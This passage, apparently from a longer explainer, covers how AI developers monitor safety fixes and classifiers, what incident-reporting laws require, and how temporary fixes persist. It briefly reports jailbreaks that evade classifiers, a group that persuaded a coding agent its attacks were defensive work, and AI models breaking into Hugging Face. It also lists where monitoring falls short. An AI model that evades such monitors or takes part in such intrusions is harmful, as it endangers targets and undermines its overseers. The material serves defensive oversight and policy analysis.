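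The first six cases were a small part of the total. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* reports 54 cases among people vaccinated by the end of August, including 39 who had received the vaccine before the pause. That is about one case per 175,000 doses, compared with one per 1.1 million when the pause began. Some of the difference comes from a broader case definition, which included clots elsewhere in the body, and some from patients who fell ill or were reported later. In December 2021, the advisers recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

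A developer should expect early reports of a bad fix to be similarly incomplete, and set its triggers low enough to allow for that. It should also consider what people will use during a pause. Most Americans could get another vaccine, so the US pause delayed relatively few vaccinations. South Africa, which also suspended the vaccine, had far fewer alternatives.

### Watching an AI fix

An AI developer can use close equivalents of these methods, along with some that medicine lacks, such as attacking its own product every night.

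| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Block and fallback rates | A sudden rise in refusals, within minutes | Attacks that get through; whether blocked requests were harmful |
| Sampled conversations | Common faults, including unexpected ones | Rare harms |
| User complaints | Overblocking that annoys people enough to write | Users who leave silently |
| Bug bounties | New jailbreaks found by skilled outsiders | Jailbreaks whose finders prefer to keep them |
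| Repeated attack tests | Known attacks that start working again | New attacks |
| Independent trackers | Differences between models on the same test | Changes made between test runs |

A falling block rate is hard to interpret, because attackers may have given up or may have found wording that the classifier misses. The developer has to read conversations to find out which, and a random sample won't help much if successful attacks are rare. The invented company handles 150 million requests a day, so if its reviewers read 10,000 at random and find nothing harmful, as many as 45,000 harmful ones could still be getting through daily. Reviewers would do better to read conversations that the classifier almost blocked, or that a slower and stronger classifier flagged afterwards.

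Disproportionality analysis works well on complaints. Suppose 40 of the company's 8,000 complaints in the month before the fix were about unanswered questions on household chemicals, compared with 30 of 2,000 in the week after. Their share has tripled, from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is a good reason to check what the classifier is blocking. News coverage of the fix could also cause such an increase.

People who leave without complaining are harder to count. The company can compare users whose requests the classifier barely blocked with users whose requests it barely allowed. The two groups should be similar, so if fewer of the blocked users come back the following week, the block is the likely reason.

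A similar indirect method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can give a rough count of undetected accounts. Suppose one monitoring system finds 40 accounts using the jailbreak, a second finds 30, and 12 accounts appear on both lists. The second system has found 12 of the first system's 40 accounts, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all accounts using the jailbreak, there are about 100, and 42 of them are on neither list. The method assumes that the two systems miss accounts independently, but a careful attacker will probably evade both, so 42 is more likely too low than too high.

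Bug bounties pay outsiders to look for problems that the developer's own systems miss. A month without reports is encouraging only if people were looking, so the developer should record how many took part and for how long.

Independent trackers often publish attack success rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 reports on AI models and keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. In its public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models, and 2.8% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks when a model comes out, so if a developer changes a classifier two weeks later, the published score may describe a safeguard that no longer exists.

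These methods leave gaps even when used together. METR's sample safety policy recommends most of them and warns that monitoring may miss malicious use, or lead to a ban only after someone has done serious harm.

### What developers have disclosed

In October 2025, OpenAI measured the effect of a safety update unusually directly. It estimated that in several kinds of conversation about mental health, ChatGPT's default model now fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often. It also warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in how it identifies them can change the numbers a lot. OpenAI wrote the standards itself, and outsiders can't check the estimate because the conversations are private.

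In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, after persuading the model that it was doing defensive security work. Anthropic's monitoring caught the activity in mid-September, and the company spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them. It said it had since developed better classifiers, but did not say how often they caught or missed such attacks.

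In its announcements about Fable 5, the company similarly gave no false positive rate for the June classifier and no rate of missed requests for the August biology update.

None of these disclosures reports a single fix's block rate, false positives and known failures both before and after release. Developers have a good reason to withhold some of this, since a list of recent misses would help attackers. But they could still publish how long they took to notice each failed fix and how many fixes they withdrew, which would help outsiders judge whether releasing the next one on little evidence was reasonable.

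### What developers must report

Incident reporting laws could fill part of this gap. The table gives the rules as of December 2026, taken from the texts reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
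|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which the EU has enforced for these models since August 2, 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| First report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
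| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Later reports | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Optional amendments | Optional amendments |
| What the public sees | Companies publish summaries of their safety documents where necessary, not incident reports | Anonymised annual summary, first due January 1, 2027 | Anonymised annual summary, first due January 1, 2028 |

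Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York opened registration for large developers on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

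The EU and California reporting deadlines start only when a developer learns of the incident or its model's part in it, so a company that monitors poorly may have less to report. New York's wording makes it harder to delay reporting by avoiding a firm conclusion, but a company that doesn't monitor for incidents may still not learn the facts that would start the deadline.

### Would a failed fix count?

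A failed fix would not usually be reportable by itself. Suppose the invented company's classifier misses the factory form in Portuguese and the company finds out before anyone gets hurt. Under the EU Code, this is a near miss, meaning it could have become a serious incident but did not. Developers have to report a pattern of near misses only if it seems connected to an actual incident. But the company may still have to update its Model Report if the failure undermines its case that the model is safe.

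If someone used the instructions to kill a neighbour, a company that had signed the Code would have to report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. The report would have to analyse the causes, including any safeguard that failed or that the user bypassed. The regulator would then learn that the fix had failed, but only after the death.

The same death would probably not be reportable in California or New York. Both laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things: death or injury from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, dangerous deception by a model against its developer, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One poisoning by a user who got the help they requested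 from a model fits none of these categories. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the high threshold for catastrophic risk.

An earlier version of New York's bill was broader. It covered "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" if the failure gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A classifier that failed to stop a weapons jailbreak might have qualified before anyone was injured. The final law omits this provision, though it allows the state office to add reporting requirements.

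Even after a dramatic failure, a company's duty to report can be unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes a report that OpenAI submitted even though the Act may not have required it.

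Reporting more failed fixes would not necessarily tell the public more, because California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California can share the reports with legislators and the governor, but those copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

Regulators can also learn about failed fixes by requesting information from developers. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies that signed the Code must keep records of their safeguards, tests and main safety decisions, so the office could ask how a company tested a rushed fix even if the fix had caused no incident.

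### Temporary fixes that stay

A temporary fix often becomes permanent because nobody has much reason to remove it. An engineer who removes it and reopens a jailbreak will get the blame. Users whose harmless questions it blocks don't know which fix is responsible, so they can't ask for its removal. The engineer who understood it may have left by the time anyone looks at it again.

Fixes can cause trouble long after people have forgotten them. In July 2025, xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts partly to instructions added by an outdated piece of code. Fixes can also interact. A company that adds one a week will have 52 after a year, and it is unlikely to test all 1,326 possible pairs.

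An expiry date means someone has to justify keeping the fix. But if a fix for a dangerous jailbreak expired after 14 days, the jailbreak would work again, so the permission to run the risky feature should expire instead. For a minor jailbreak, the company can let the fix lapse. When Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people for 188 days, a review date might not have produced a better image model any sooner, but Google would have had to decide whether a narrower restriction was enough.

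Reviews are useful only if someone brings new evidence. Every month, the company could count the requests that one fix blocked and no other safeguard would have stopped. Suppose there are 4,000, and reviewers read a random 200 and find none harmful. Then probably no more than about 1.5% of the 4,000, or 60 requests, were harmful, so the fix is mostly blocking legitimate use.

A lack of recent attacks isn't enough reason to remove a fix, because attackers may have stopped trying once it started working. The company should first run the original attack and new variants on a private copy of the system without the fix. If other safeguards now stop them, it can remove the fix, starting with a small share of users. If the attacks still work, it should keep the fix and set a new review date.
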